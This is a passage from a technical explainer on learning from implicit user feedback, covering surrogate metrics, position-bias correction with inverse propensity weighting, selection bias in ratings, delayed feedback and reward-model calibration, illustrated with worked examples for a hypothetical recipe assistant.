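One reaction can be used to estimate how often users value the posts they react to in other ways. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users click "See less often" on 2% of the posts they don't value and on none of the posts they do. If 10,000 posts that users replied to drew 60 of these clicks, then users didn't value about 3,000 of those posts (60 ÷ 0.02), and the probability that a user values a post they replied to is about 70%. If 10,000 retweeted posts drew only 20 clicks, the probability for retweets is about 90%. The same calculation works for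 combinations of reactions, such as opening a post, replying to it and then retweeting it, as long as enough posts received that combination.

Without a preset ranking of these actions, the model learned from real data on millions of Twitter users that retweets were stronger evidence of value than replies, and replies stronger evidence than opening a post.

The 2% has to come from somewhere, and this is the weakest part of the method. Milli and colleagues compare posts that Twitter had chosen at random with posts that its algorithm had chosen. Suppose users open 10% of the random posts and 16% of the algorithm's, and the designers guess that users value 30% of the first group and 60% of the second. If x is the share of valued posts that users open and y the share of unwanted ones, then

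0.10 = 0.3x + 0.7y

0.16 = 0.6x + 0.4y

which gives x = 24% and y = 4%. Milli and colleagues also assume that half of all posts are valued. Out of 10,000 posts, 5,000 are then unwanted and users open 200 of those. If users click "See less often" on four of the opened posts, the rate is 2%.

But the 30% and 60% were guesses. If the 60% is changed to 50%, the solution is x = 31% and y = 1%, so users open only 50 unwanted posts and the rate becomes 8%. The team would then infer a quarter as many unwanted posts from the same clicks. Milli and colleagues call this step a heuristic that needs care. They also note that if Twitter had trained its algorithm to attract clicks, people would open more of its posts for reasons unrelated to value.

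The method also assumes that the anchor carries information about value whatever else the user did, and that it doesn't cause any of the other recorded behaviour. The second assumption is plausible for a button that removes the post from view, since clicking it is usually the last thing a user does with the post. A click must also be equally strong evidence whether or not the user had opened the post first.

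Milli and colleagues doubted that engagement measured value, so they assessed their model qualitatively rather than by checking whether engagement went up. They used ideas that social scientists apply to tests of personality or intelligence. This approach is consistent with their doubt, but it provides no quantitative evidence that users were better off.

Choosing an anchor is a value judgement. If the anchor is "See less often", value means roughly "not unwanted", and a user may never click the button for a gripping post that they later regret reading. A recipe assistant anchored on thumbs-down would get a different metric from one anchored on a button labelled "I cooked this".

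### When a metric moves the wrong way

A metric can also improve because the product got worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a well-known case from Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results. Two of the organisation's key metrics went up: searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again when they didn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on ads because the ordinary results were so bad.

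The first of these metrics has two parts that should move in opposite directions:

searches per user = sessions per user × searches per session

Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with two searches each, or 20 searches in total. If bad results raise searches per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. A better search engine should answer people in fewer searches, which gives them a reason to come back more often. Bing's main metric was sessions per user, according to HackerNoon's *An interview with Ronny Kohavi on trustworthy experiments*.

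Bing later made its results worse on purpose to see what would happen. Sigerson and colleagues quote the finding that users put more effort into refining their searches but "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently". In the example, if sessions dropped from 10 to 8, the total would be 17.6 searches. The metric would eventually move in the right direction, but a short experiment would have ended by then.

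Messages per user has the same flaw in a chat assistant. If the assistant leaves the oven temperature out of a recipe, the user will ask for it, and the extra message counts as more use. A team can check for this flaw by copying Bing's experiment on a small scale, giving a few users a version it knows to be slightly worse, such as an older model, and seeing whether the metric falls. If the metric rises, at least one of its signals probably has the wrong sign or too much weight.

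Other metrics measure short-term effects accurately but are misleading about long-term ones. Greg Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon because they increased revenue in the very short term. Amazon kept them for months, until it could show that they hurt both customer happiness and revenue in the long term.

### Short-term proxies for long-term outcomes

Most companies care whether people will still be using the product in six months, but they can't wait that long before every decision. Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities to compare how they deal with this. In their standard case, a team changes a ranking algorithm, records a week of clicks, comments and return visits, and wants to predict the effect on the number of daily users six months later. They note that teams changing a chatbot's model or instructions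 may have a similar problem.

The simplest solution is to measure the same thing early, such as daily users after one week, and perhaps multiply the effect by a conversion factor. The experts call this an autosurrogate. A surrogate index is more elaborate. It predicts the long-term outcome Y from several early signals S and background facts about the user X, such as country:

index = E[Y | S, X]

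The team calculates this prediction for every user in the experiment and compares the two groups' averages. The experts agreed that an index often fails to beat the autosurrogate. They were also wary of complicated indexes, because people stop trusting a number when nobody can explain why it changed. An index is more useful when the outcome is rare, as with travel bookings, or when the product is new.

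Netflix tested how well early results predict later ones, using 1,098 versions from 200 old A/B tests. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that predictions after 14 days agreed with the results after 63 days 95% of the time, and that their precision for launch decisions was 79%. Agreement can be much higher than precision because most versions in a typical set of tests aren't worth launching. Suppose a team launches 100 of 1,000 versions based on early predictions, and 21 of them turn out not to be worth launching. If the predictions also miss 29 good versions, they are wrong 50 times in all, which is still 95% agreement even though about one launch in five was unjustified. A team should therefore ask for the precision as well as the agreement.

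Even when an effect keeps its direction, its size can change a lot over time. A new notification badge at Pinterest raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more ads were sometimes more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The experts also said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, a one-week test will show only about 15% of its final size.

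The experts thought complete reversals were rare and suspected that the literature exaggerates them because they make better stories. But reversals are more common when a company changes how it judges content quality.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook removed some quality checks from ranking for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
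| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |

For assistants, a change that makes replies more accurate and less flattering is also a change in quality, so the reassuring average from Netflix may not apply to it.

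#### Why correlation across users is not enough

Checking whether users who produce more of a signal stay longer is a common shortcut, but it doesn't show whether increasing the signal would improve retention. Suppose the recipe assistant's heavy users send 100 messages a month and 90% of them stay, while its light users send 10 and 50% stay. Across users, each extra message is associated with 0.44 percentage points more retention. A new version then asks everyone unnecessary questions, adding five messages per user. Extrapolating from this correlation gives a 2.2-point gain in retention. But heavy users send more messages and stay longer because they cook more, and the update doesn't make anyone cook more.

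More sophisticated statistics may not solve this. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, researchers knew the true effect of showing more ads and tried to recover it from ordinary usage data. According to Sigerson and colleagues, they used detailed controls, repeated observations of the same users and several other standard techniques, but the estimates were often biased and some had the wrong sign. Meta chose hearts as a signal based on a correlation with second-week use, which could be misleading in the same way.

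Biased proxies can still be useful. A company choosing between two versions mainly needs to know which is better, and it can get that right even with a poor estimate of the difference. Two organisations at the workshop had built indexes from ordinary usage data and found that decisions based on them mostly agreed with decisions based on long-term results. But a company can learn whether its own proxy picks the better version only by checking it against experiments.

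#### Checking a proxy against past experiments

To check a proxy, the team collects old A/B tests for which it knows the long-term outcome. It calculates each test's effect on the proxy and on the outcome, then counts how often the proxy would have led to the right decision. It should do this separately for important groups, such as new and long-standing users, because a proxy that works on average can fail for some of them. *PROXIMA* proposes an automated way to find those groups.

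When the effects in the old tests are small, chance differences between groups can produce a misleading correlation. One group in a test will happen to have slightly more heavy users than the other, and it will then score higher on both messages and retention. Over hundreds of tests of changes that did nothing, the two effects will look correlated, but this only reflects the correlation across users. The team can avoid this by splitting each test's users at random and measuring the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other, because a chance surplus of heavy users in one half doesn't predict a surplus in the other.

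A proxy that passes can still fail on the next change. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work* (2026) lists the conditions for applying a model from an earlier group of users to a new experiment: the users and their early signals must be comparable, a given set of signals must still predict the same outcome, and the new change must affect the signals much as earlier changes did. An index also relies on the change affecting the outcome only through the signals in the index. If an update makes the recipe assistant's advice subtly unsafe, users may copy as many recipes as before but leave months later, when they find out.

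Teams don't always have to rely on old data, because when people join an experiment over several weeks, the first reach the 30-day mark while others are still new. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work* treats choosing a decision date as choosing how many real outcomes to wait for, and uses predictions for the rest. This is a practical starting point for a product that hasn't built up a set of long experiments, because each test that runs to the end can also be used to check the proxy next time.

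## Correcting for what users saw and who chose to respond

People click links near the top of a page more often, partly because more of them look there. This is position bias. Joachims's 2002 method tried to avoid it by learning only from comparisons between a clicked link and the unclicked links above it. But those comparisons can only contradict the order that users saw, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out, so a system trained on them tends to turn its own ranking upside down. They propose keeping every click and correcting for the chance that the user looked at the result:

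P(click) = P(examined) × P(relevant)

"Examined" means the user looked at the result, and "relevant" means this user would click it after looking. In the simplest version, the chance that a user examines a result depends only on its rank.

Suppose the recipe assistant answers a search with a list of recipes. Recipe A is at the top and recipe B is further down.

| Per 1,000 searches | Recipe A | Recipe B |
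| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks | 240 | 100 |
| Users who examine it | 800 | 200 |
| Corrected relevance | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A gets more than twice as many clicks, but half the people who looked at B wanted it, compared with 30% for A.

Dividing each click by the probability of examination is called inverse propensity weighting. A click on A counts as 1.25 clicks (1 ÷ 0.8) and a click on B counts as 5. To see why this works, let r be 1 if the user finds a result relevant and 0 otherwise, let o be 1 if they examine it and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that o is 1. A click happens when both are 1, so the weighted click is o × r / p, and its average is

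E[o × r / p] = E[o] × r / p

= p × r / p = r

The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average. It can be far off for a single search, where a relevant B scores either 0 or 5 rather than 1. The second line also requires p to be above zero. If the system never shows a recipe, no weight can recover its relevance, which is one reason live systems sometimes explore by showing items that aren't predicted to do well.

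To train a ranking function, Joachims and colleagues divide the rank that a candidate function would give each clicked result by the propensity, add up these values over all clicks in the log, and choose the function with the smallest sum. Results without clicks don't enter the sum, so nobody has to decide whether users rejected or missed them. The method also works when each query occurs only once, as is common when people search their own files.

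People sometimes click on irrelevant results. If they do this equally often at every rank, the relevance estimates will be wrong, but with enough data the best ranking function still has the lowest total. The errors matter more if people click too readily at the top because they trust the system, which researchers call trust bias. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, uses a model that allows for it:

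P(click) = α × P(relevant) + β

α and β depend on rank, and β covers clicks on irrelevant results. If users who examine the top recipe always click it when it is relevant and click it 10% of the time when it isn't, then α is 0.72 and β is 0.08. Recipe A's relevance is then (0.24 − 0.08) ÷ 0.72, or 0.22 instead of 0.30.

### Estimating how often people look

The most direct way to estimate the propensities is to move results at random. For a small share of searches, the system swaps the top result with one from a randomly chosen lower rank. If the same recipe gets 300 clicks per 1,000 searches at rank 1 and 75 at rank 5, users are a quarter as likely to examine rank 5 as rank 1. The recipe's relevance can't explain the difference because it is the same at both ranks.

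The experiment provides only the ratios between propensities, but these are enough to rank results. If the team sets the propensity of A's position to 1 and B's to 0.25, A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.40. Both scores are lower than before by the same factor, so B still ranks higher.

Teams that have run A/B tests of different ranking functions already have suitable data. The same result will have appeared at different ranks for different users, so the teams can compare its click rates at those ranks.

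*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses when clicks can separate the effect of position from that of relevance. If A is always first and B always second, click rates of 24% and 10% fit the explanation above, in which B is better. They fit equally well if users examine both positions half the time and the relevances are 0.48 and 0.20, which makes A better. More clicks wouldn't settle which explanation is right, but a result that appeared in both positions would. Positions can also be linked in a chain. For example, one result that appears at ranks 1 and 2 and another that appears at ranks 2 and 3 together link ranks 1 and 3.

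Similar results can replace identical ones if the model assumes that similar results have similar relevance. Describing each recipe in more detail helps the model predict clicks, but leaves fewer recipes that look alike at different ranks.

Hager and colleagues also tried to explain why models that learn position effects and relevance together perform worse when a better ranking system collected the clicks. In their simulations, a good ranking system did no harm as long as positions were linked and the model could represent how users behaved. It did harm when the model was missing something, as in one test where the model had only 100 of the 136 features of each result that the ranking system used. In that test, the model's errors grew as the system ordered the results less randomly.

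Weighting each example by the inverse of the probability that the system would place that result at that rank removed the extra error. The weighting had no effect when the ranking was completely fixed, because each result could then appear at only one rank. A team can use this weighting only if it has recorded those probabilities or can estimate them.

### When few people look

Inverse propensity weighting becomes unreliable when the propensity p is small, because a few clicks then carry very large weights. For one search, the weighted click has a variance of r/p − r², where r is now the probability that the result is relevant. The table shows the effect on the estimate for a recipe with a relevance of 0.5 after 1,000 searches.

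| Users who examine it | Weight of one click | Expected clicks | Typical error in the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.25 | 400 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 5 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 0.22 |

In the last row, getting three clicks instead of five lowers the estimated relevance from 0.5 to 0.3.

Clipping sets a floor for the propensities, which reduces random error but adds bias. With a floor of 5%, each click in the last row counts as 20 instead of 100. The typical error from chance falls to about 0.04, but the average estimate also falls, from 0.5 to 0.1, so this floor would be much too high for a recipe that so few people see. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, clipping helped when there were few clicks. More generally, they found that underestimating small propensities could be harmful, while overestimating them was tolerable.

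Teams often have a second source of information, a model that predicts how users will react. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, start from the prediction and use the log to correct it:

estimate = prediction + (observed reaction − prediction) / p

The estimate is the prediction, plus a correction wherever the log contains a reaction. If the predictions are right, the corrections average out to zero even if p is wrong. They average out to the amount by which the predictions were off if p is right. The method is called doubly robust because it needs only the predictions or p to be right, not both.

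It can also help when both are somewhat wrong. Say 50% of users liked a recipe, but the model predicts 40%. The team thinks 25% of users rate the recipe, but only 20% do. Whether users rate it doesn't depend on whether they liked it.

- The prediction alone gives 0.40
- Inverse propensity weighting alone gives 0.50 × 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.40
- The doubly robust estimate is 0.40 + (0.50 − 0.40) × 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.48

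The remaining error of 0.02 is the product of the prediction's error (0.10) and the relative error in the propensity (0.20). Random variation is usually lower too, because the large weights multiply only the gap between the reaction and the prediction. But if the team's propensity is less than half the true one, the correction overshoots so far that the prediction alone would be more accurate.

The formula doesn't work directly on clicks, because the team can't tell whether a user rejected an unclicked result or never saw it. Oosterhuis instead uses the average examination rate at each rank, and compares the actual clicks with the number that the prediction implies for that rank. In simulations with lists of five results, this method needed fewer than a million logged interactions to do as well as inverse propensity weighting did with a billion.

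### Tests on search engines

Joachims and colleagues first tested their method on simulated clicks. They took a Yahoo collection of search results with expert ratings, ranked the results with a weak system and generated clicks, about a third of them on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the corrected ranking function approached the quality of one trained on all the expert ratings. A function trained on uncorrected clicks hardly improved, because more data doesn't remove bias. With few clicks, the uncorrected function did better because the large weights made the corrected one erratic.

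They then tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. They estimated the propensities from a week of random swaps, and these fell from 1 at the top rank to about 0.12 at rank 21. For training, they used about 7,200 clicks from three weeks of ordinary use. To compare two ranking functions, they mixed the results into a single list, so that both functions competed for the same positions, and the function whose results drew more clicks won.

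| Corrected function against | Wins | Losses | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The search engine's hand-tuned function | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| A function trained on uncorrected clicks | 95 | 60 | 102 |

This was a small test, but real users decided it, and chance is an unlikely explanation for either result (p = 0.001 and 0.006).

Results on a much larger dataset were less encouraging. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used data from Baidu, a Chinese search engine that has released 1.2 billion search sessions and expert labels for about 7,000 queries. They found strong position bias, and correcting for it made their models better at predicting clicks but not consistently better at ranking results the way the experts would.

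Among six language models trained from scratch, the best used no correction and scored 8.48 on a standard measure of ranking quality, where a random order scores 6.69. Two corrected versions of the same model scored 7.45 and 7.80. BM25, an old keyword-matching formula that doesn't learn from clicks, scored 9.54.

There are several possible reasons. Baidu's clicks came only from the top ten results, while the experts also labelled documents from much further down. Only about 13% of the labelled queries appeared in the click data that the researchers analysed. Baidu's results probably changed position because of context that the dataset leaves out, not at random. Finally, users and experts may want different things.

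That last possibility affects how to read both studies. Correcting for position can make clicks a better record of what users would click if they saw everything, but it doesn't make clicks equivalent to expert judgements, so a team that cares about accuracy, for instance, needs to measure it separately.

### Ratings from people who chose to give them

Users choose which items to rate, and they tend to watch and rate movies they like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this with the same weights, where p is now the probability that a user rates an item. The paper compares a recommendation to a drug because in both cases the outcome is known only for people who took it.

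In one experiment, a complete table of movie ratings was built and 95% of it was hidden, with low ratings the most likely to be hidden. Two sets of predictions were then evaluated. Set 1 wrongly predicted five stars for some movies users would give one star. Set 2 made the same number of mistakes, but on movies users would give four stars, so its mistakes were smaller.

| Average error in stars | Set 1 | Set 2 |
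| --- | --- | --- |
| All ratings (the truth) | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Visible ratings only | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Visible ratings, weighted | 0.102 | 0.026 |

A team that looked only at the visible ratings would have strongly preferred Set 1, the worse predictions, because users had rated so few of the movies it got wrong. The researchers also tried dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of possible ratings, which adds a slight bias but often reduces random variation.

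For a test on real ratings, they used a Yahoo dataset in which 15,400 users had given more than 300,000 ratings to songs of their own choosing. Of these users, 5,400 had also rated ten songs picked at random. Comparing the two kinds of ratings shows how much a user's opinion of a song affects the chance that they rate it:

P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

For example, say users rate 2% of all songs. One-star ratings make up 10% of the ratings they volunteer but 50% of the ratings they give randomly chosen songs, while for five-star ratings the shares are 30% and 5%. So users rate 0.4% of the songs they would give one star and 12% of those they would give five. Each volunteered one-star rating should therefore get 30 times the weight of a five-star one.

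Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700 of them, to estimate these propensities and kept the rest for testing. Weighting reduced the mean squared error of the predictions from 1.891 to 0.989, so the typical error fell from about 1.4 stars to about 1 star.

They also set up a mock online shop in which 290 paid workers looked for a coat they would like to buy. The workers then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. This time the researchers estimated the propensities without random ratings, using facts such as the worker's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. The mean squared error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. The two datasets differ in many ways, but Yahoo's small random sample may explain part of its larger improvement.

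### What silence means

A low rating at least shows that someone was unhappy. With copying there is no such evidence, because users who dislike a reply do the same thing as most users who like it, which is nothing. Wang and colleagues designed a method called ImplicitRM to train reward models on this kind of data. It starts from their equation, in which a copy requires both that the user liked the reply and that they are willing to act on it. This gives four groups of users:

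| | Willing to act | Not willing to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liked the reply | Copies it | Silent |
| Didn't like the reply | Silent | Silent |

The log can't distinguish the three silent groups, so the method estimates how likely each one is. If y is the estimated probability that the user liked the reply and t is the probability that they are willing to act, then

P(liked | silent) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

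Suppose y, the probability that a user likes the reply, is 0.8, and only users who like it copy it. If 10% of those users copy it, then 80 out of 1,000 users do, and 720 of the 920 silent users liked it. Silence therefore lowers the probability that a user liked the reply only from 0.80 to 0.78. If 90% copy it, then 720 users do, and only 80 of the 280 silent users liked it, so silence lowers the probability to 0.29.

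ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model, one to estimate y and one to estimate t. In each round, it uses their current estimates to calculate the probabilities of the four groups, then trains both networks as if those probabilities were correct. A silent user with a 0.78 probability of being a positive example counts as 78% of a positive example and 22% of a negative one.

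#### Can the method separate liking from acting?

The log contains only the product of y and t, so it looks the same whether 80% of users like a reply and 10% act, or the other way round. Swapping the labels of ImplicitRM's two networks would leave the training objective unchanged, so something outside the equations has to determine which network learns preference. The underlying language model may help, since it was already a reward model in the main experiments, but ImplicitRM also did well with general-purpose models.

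Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the probabilities of the four groups are correct. But calculating those probabilities requires correct values of y and t, which the method is meant to learn. The proof therefore shows that training would stay at the right answer once it got there, but not that it would get there.

Randomisation is harder to use here than in search. A team could enlarge the copy button for a random half of users, which would make them more willing to copy without changing how much they like the replies. If copying doubled, the team would know that willingness to copy, t, had doubled, but not whether it had gone from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. In search, the unknown constant is the same for every result and cancels out. Here it can differ between factual answers and conversation, and that difference is the bias the team wants to remove.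 To remove it, the team needs either an assumption about how willingness varies or a separate measurement of how much people like each kind of reply.

#### What the experiments found

The experiments used simulated reactions. Wang and colleagues took three public datasets of rated replies and counted each reply as liked if its rating was above the median and disliked if it was below. In their formula, users always act on replies they like and have a 50% chance of acting on the others. They then hid or restored positive reactions at random until a chosen share remained.

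This simulation doesn't match the theory, which assumes that users' willingness to act on a given reply is unrelated to whether they like it. Hiding reactions at random also gives every liked reply the same chance of losing its reaction. The simulation therefore leaves out the problem that motivated the method, which is that people copy some kinds of good reply much more than others.

The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained (R², where 1 is perfect).

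| Dataset | Treating silence as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three, but a competing method, SelectMix, had a lower average absolute error on the first two. Older methods that allow for some silent users being satisfied also achieved most of the improvement over the simplest approach. The choice of method matters most when reactions are rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over treating silence as dislike was about 0.65 when 10% of liked replies got a reaction, and 0.10 when 90% did.

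The researchers also used the reward models to train two language models to refuse harmful requests. With ImplicitRM, the larger model responded safely to 93% of requests in the HarmBench benchmark, according to an AI judge, compared with 90% with SelectMix and 84% when silence counted as dislike. These results make ImplicitRM worth trying, but they don't show that it can infer what real users think from what they copy.

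### Reactions that arrive late

Some users are silent only because they haven't reacted yet. Someone who clicks on an advert may buy the product weeks later. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of conversions (purchases or similar actions) happened on the first day after the click, and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. A team that waits 30 days for complete data ends up with an outdated model, but a team that immediately counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a negative example will underestimate how many people buy, especially after recent clicks.

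*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) deals with this by adding a second model, which predicts how long conversions take. The formula for silence applies here too. Now y is the probability that a person will eventually buy, and t is the share of eventual purchases that normally happen by this point. If 20% of people who click eventually buy within 30 days, and their delays follow the pattern in Criteo's data, the chance that someone who hasn't bought yet will still do so is

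- 20% immediately after the click
- 9% after one day
- 5% after 15 days
- 0% after 30 days

A day-old click without a purchase can therefore count as 9% of a positive example. A lack of feedback on a chatbot's reply is harder to interpret. Old clicks show how long purchases took, but if a user doesn't respond to a recipe from the chatbot, waiting longer won't reveal whether they liked it.

The method can go wrong if delays change. Suppose the shop starts sending a reminder, and people who would have bought on day ten now buy on day one. Total sales stay the same, but a model fitted to the old delays will take the rise in early sales as a sign of growth and predict too many sales overall.

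Systems that train continuously can also use a simpler correction. They record every click as a negative example immediately and add a positive example if the person buys. With 1,000 clicks and 200 purchases, this makes 1,200 examples, of which 16.7% are positive. The model's estimate b is too low because each buyer appears twice, and b ÷ (1 − b) restores the true rate of 20%. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) compared this correction, called fake negative calibration, with four other approaches, including Chapelle's, and then tested the best of the five on live traffic.

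### Asking a random sample

A team can also find out what silent users think by asking some of them. The product might pick one reply in 100 at random and ask the reader whether it helped. Because the team controls who gets the question, it knows the exact probability of asking. The team can also ask about some kinds of reply more often than others, such as one in 20 conversational replies and one in 200 factual ones, and weight the answers by 20 and 200 respectively.

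A survey like this can supply t, readers' willingness to act, which can't be estimated from copying alone. Suppose 80% of surveyed readers liked the assistant's factual answers and 80% liked its conversation, while according to the log, readers copied 24% of the factual answers and 4% of the conversational replies. If people only copy what they like, t is 30% for factual answers (0.24 ÷ 0.8) and 5% for conversation. The team can put these values into the formula for silence instead of hoping that a model will find them.

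Choosing people at random doesn't guarantee that they will answer. Suppose the team asks 1,000 users, of whom 800 use the product occasionally and 200 use it a lot.

| | Occasional users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked | 800 | 200 |
| Answered | 80 | 100 |
| Satisfied | 40 | 90 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 2 |

Of the 180 people who answered, 130 (72%) were satisfied, but heavy users were five times as likely to answer. Weighting the answers to correct for this gives an estimate of 580 satisfied users out of 1,000, or 58%. Dudík and colleagues use surveys to explain doubly robust estimation. Facts such as age, sex and income can help predict both who will answer and what they would say, and the doubly robust estimate combines the two predictions.

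Using these weights means assuming that within each group, the people who answered are like those who didn't, which we can't check from the survey. If all 820 people who didn't answer were dissatisfied, the true figure would be 13%, and if they were all satisfied, it would be 95%. Narrowing this range requires a larger share of people to answer, not just a larger sample, so a one-tap question may be better than a detailed form.

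If nearly everyone answers, a survey needs only about 400 answers to estimate satisfaction to within 5 percentage points. That is enough to check a metric but usually too few to train a model. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small random sample to adjust the propensities and predictions, then train on the much larger biased log. Keeping some of the random answers out of training, as Schnabel and colleagues did, lets the team check whether the correction worked.

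A survey about the replies users received can't measure whether they would have preferred something the system never shows. Yahoo's users rated songs picked at random, including some a recommender might never have played them. To collect similar data, a chat assistant would have to give some users replies predicted to be worse, which burdens them much more than answering a survey question.

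## Training a model on logged ratings

Once a team has dealt with the worst biases in its log, it can train a model on the remaining data. The right method depends mostly on the form of the data. Each method trains the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is.

| What the log contains | Example | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts | A user opened a recipe three times | Confidence-weighted matrix factorisation | A ranking of existing items |
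| Single yes/no reactions | A thumbs-up on one reply | Classifier | A reward model |
| Pairs | A user preferred reply A to reply B | Bradley–Terry loss | A reward model |
| Grades | Satisfaction from 1 to 4 | Ordinal regression | A reward model |
| Single yes/no reactions | A thumbs-up on one reply | KTO | An updated language model |
| Pairs | A user preferred reply A to reply B | DPO | An updated language model |

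### Counts of behaviour

A recommender often has millions of counts and no ratings. Hu and colleagues give each user and each TV show a list of numbers, x for the user and y for the show. To predict a preference, they multiply the matching numbers and add up the results, written x·y. Training finds the numbers that minimise

loss = Σ c × (p − x·y)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all the numbers in x and y)

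As before, p is 1 if the user watched any of the show and 0 otherwise, and c is the confidence weight. If the model predicts 0.5, its squared error is 0.25 whether p is 0 or 1. Multiplied by c, that error adds 0.25 to the loss for a show the user never watched and 20.25 for one they watched twice. The λ term keeps the model's learned numbers small so that it doesn't just memorise the log.

The sum covers every combination of user and show, about five billion in the researchers' data. To make this manageable, they hold the shows' numbers fixed and solve for the users' numbers, then do the reverse, and repeat both steps about ten times.

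They tested the method by predicting which new shows 300,000 households would watch in the following week. The table gives the average position of the watched shows in each household's ranked list, where 0% is the top and a random order would give 50%.

| Method | Average position |
| --- | --- |
| Most popular shows first | 16.5% |
| Factorising the raw viewing counts | 13.4% |
| Shows similar to ones already watched | 10.7% |
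| Factorising 1s and 0s with equal weights | 10.5% |
| Factorising 1s and 0s with confidence weights | 8.6% |

The three factorisation results used 100 numbers for each user and each show; with 200, the full method reached 8.4%. Most of its advantage over raw counts came from treating a count as evidence that somebody likes a show rather than as a measure of how much they like it. The researchers also reduced the weight of shows that played in a row on the same channel, because the viewer might have fallen asleep. The third show counted half and the fifth hardly at all.

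This method works well for a fixed catalogue, but it can't score a new chatbot reply because the reply has no viewing history. A chatbot's reward model therefore has to take the reply's text as input.

### Single yes/no ratings

The simplest reward model is a classifier that reads the conversation and the reply and estimates the probability p that the user will react. Its loss, called binary cross-entropy, is

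−log p if the user reacted, and −log(1 − p) if they didn't

An estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the user reacted and 2.30 if they didn't, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Han and colleagues trained their model for predicting hearts this way, starting from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and using up to ten turns of the conversation as input. On later conversations, the model had an AUROC of 0.85, which means that it scores a randomly chosen message with a heart higher than a randomly chosen message without one 85% of the time.

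It's hard to tell from a single rating whether the user reacted to the reply or to something else in the conversation. To measure how much this matters, the team randomly kept one reply from each pair in a public dataset and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two replies than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

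This is reassuring, but the test was easier than learning from real logs in one respect. Each remaining reply had an even chance of being the preferred one, so the prompt did not help predict the label. In Meta's product, the prompt is a strong clue to the label because users often leave hearts when they say goodbye.

### Correcting for rare reactions

Users put hearts on about 0.1% of messages, but Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in the training data to give the classifier enough positive examples. As a result, its scores are far too high to read as probabilities.

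Suppose a team has a million messages, 1,000 with hearts and 999,000 without. To reach 10%, it keeps all the hearts and a random 9,000 of the others, which is 0.9% of them. This makes the odds of a heart 111 times as high as in the real product. To undo this, the team multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds:

(0.001 ÷ 0.999) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.009

A score of 0.50 means odds of 1, which become 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9%.

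| Classifier's score | Corrected probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The correction matters when a team combines signals. For example, a team might train a second classifier on all messages to predict thumbs-down, then subtract its score from the heart score.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart score | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Thumbs-down score | 0.03 | 0.005 |
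| Difference without correction | 0.47 | 0.195 |
| Corrected heart probability | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Difference after correction | −2.1% | −0.3% |

Users are about three times as likely to give A a thumbs-down as a heart, and B is the better choice if a heart and a thumbs-down are given equal weight. Without the correction, however, A appears much better than B.

Setting a threshold also requires real probabilities. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes training a model to estimate the true probability that a reply is acceptable, and leaving the trade-offs to the rule that decides whether to show the reply, refuse or try again. If a bad reply does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the product should show only replies with at least an 80% chance of being good. If the team later finds that the harm only equals the benefit, it can lower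 the threshold to 50% without retraining anything.

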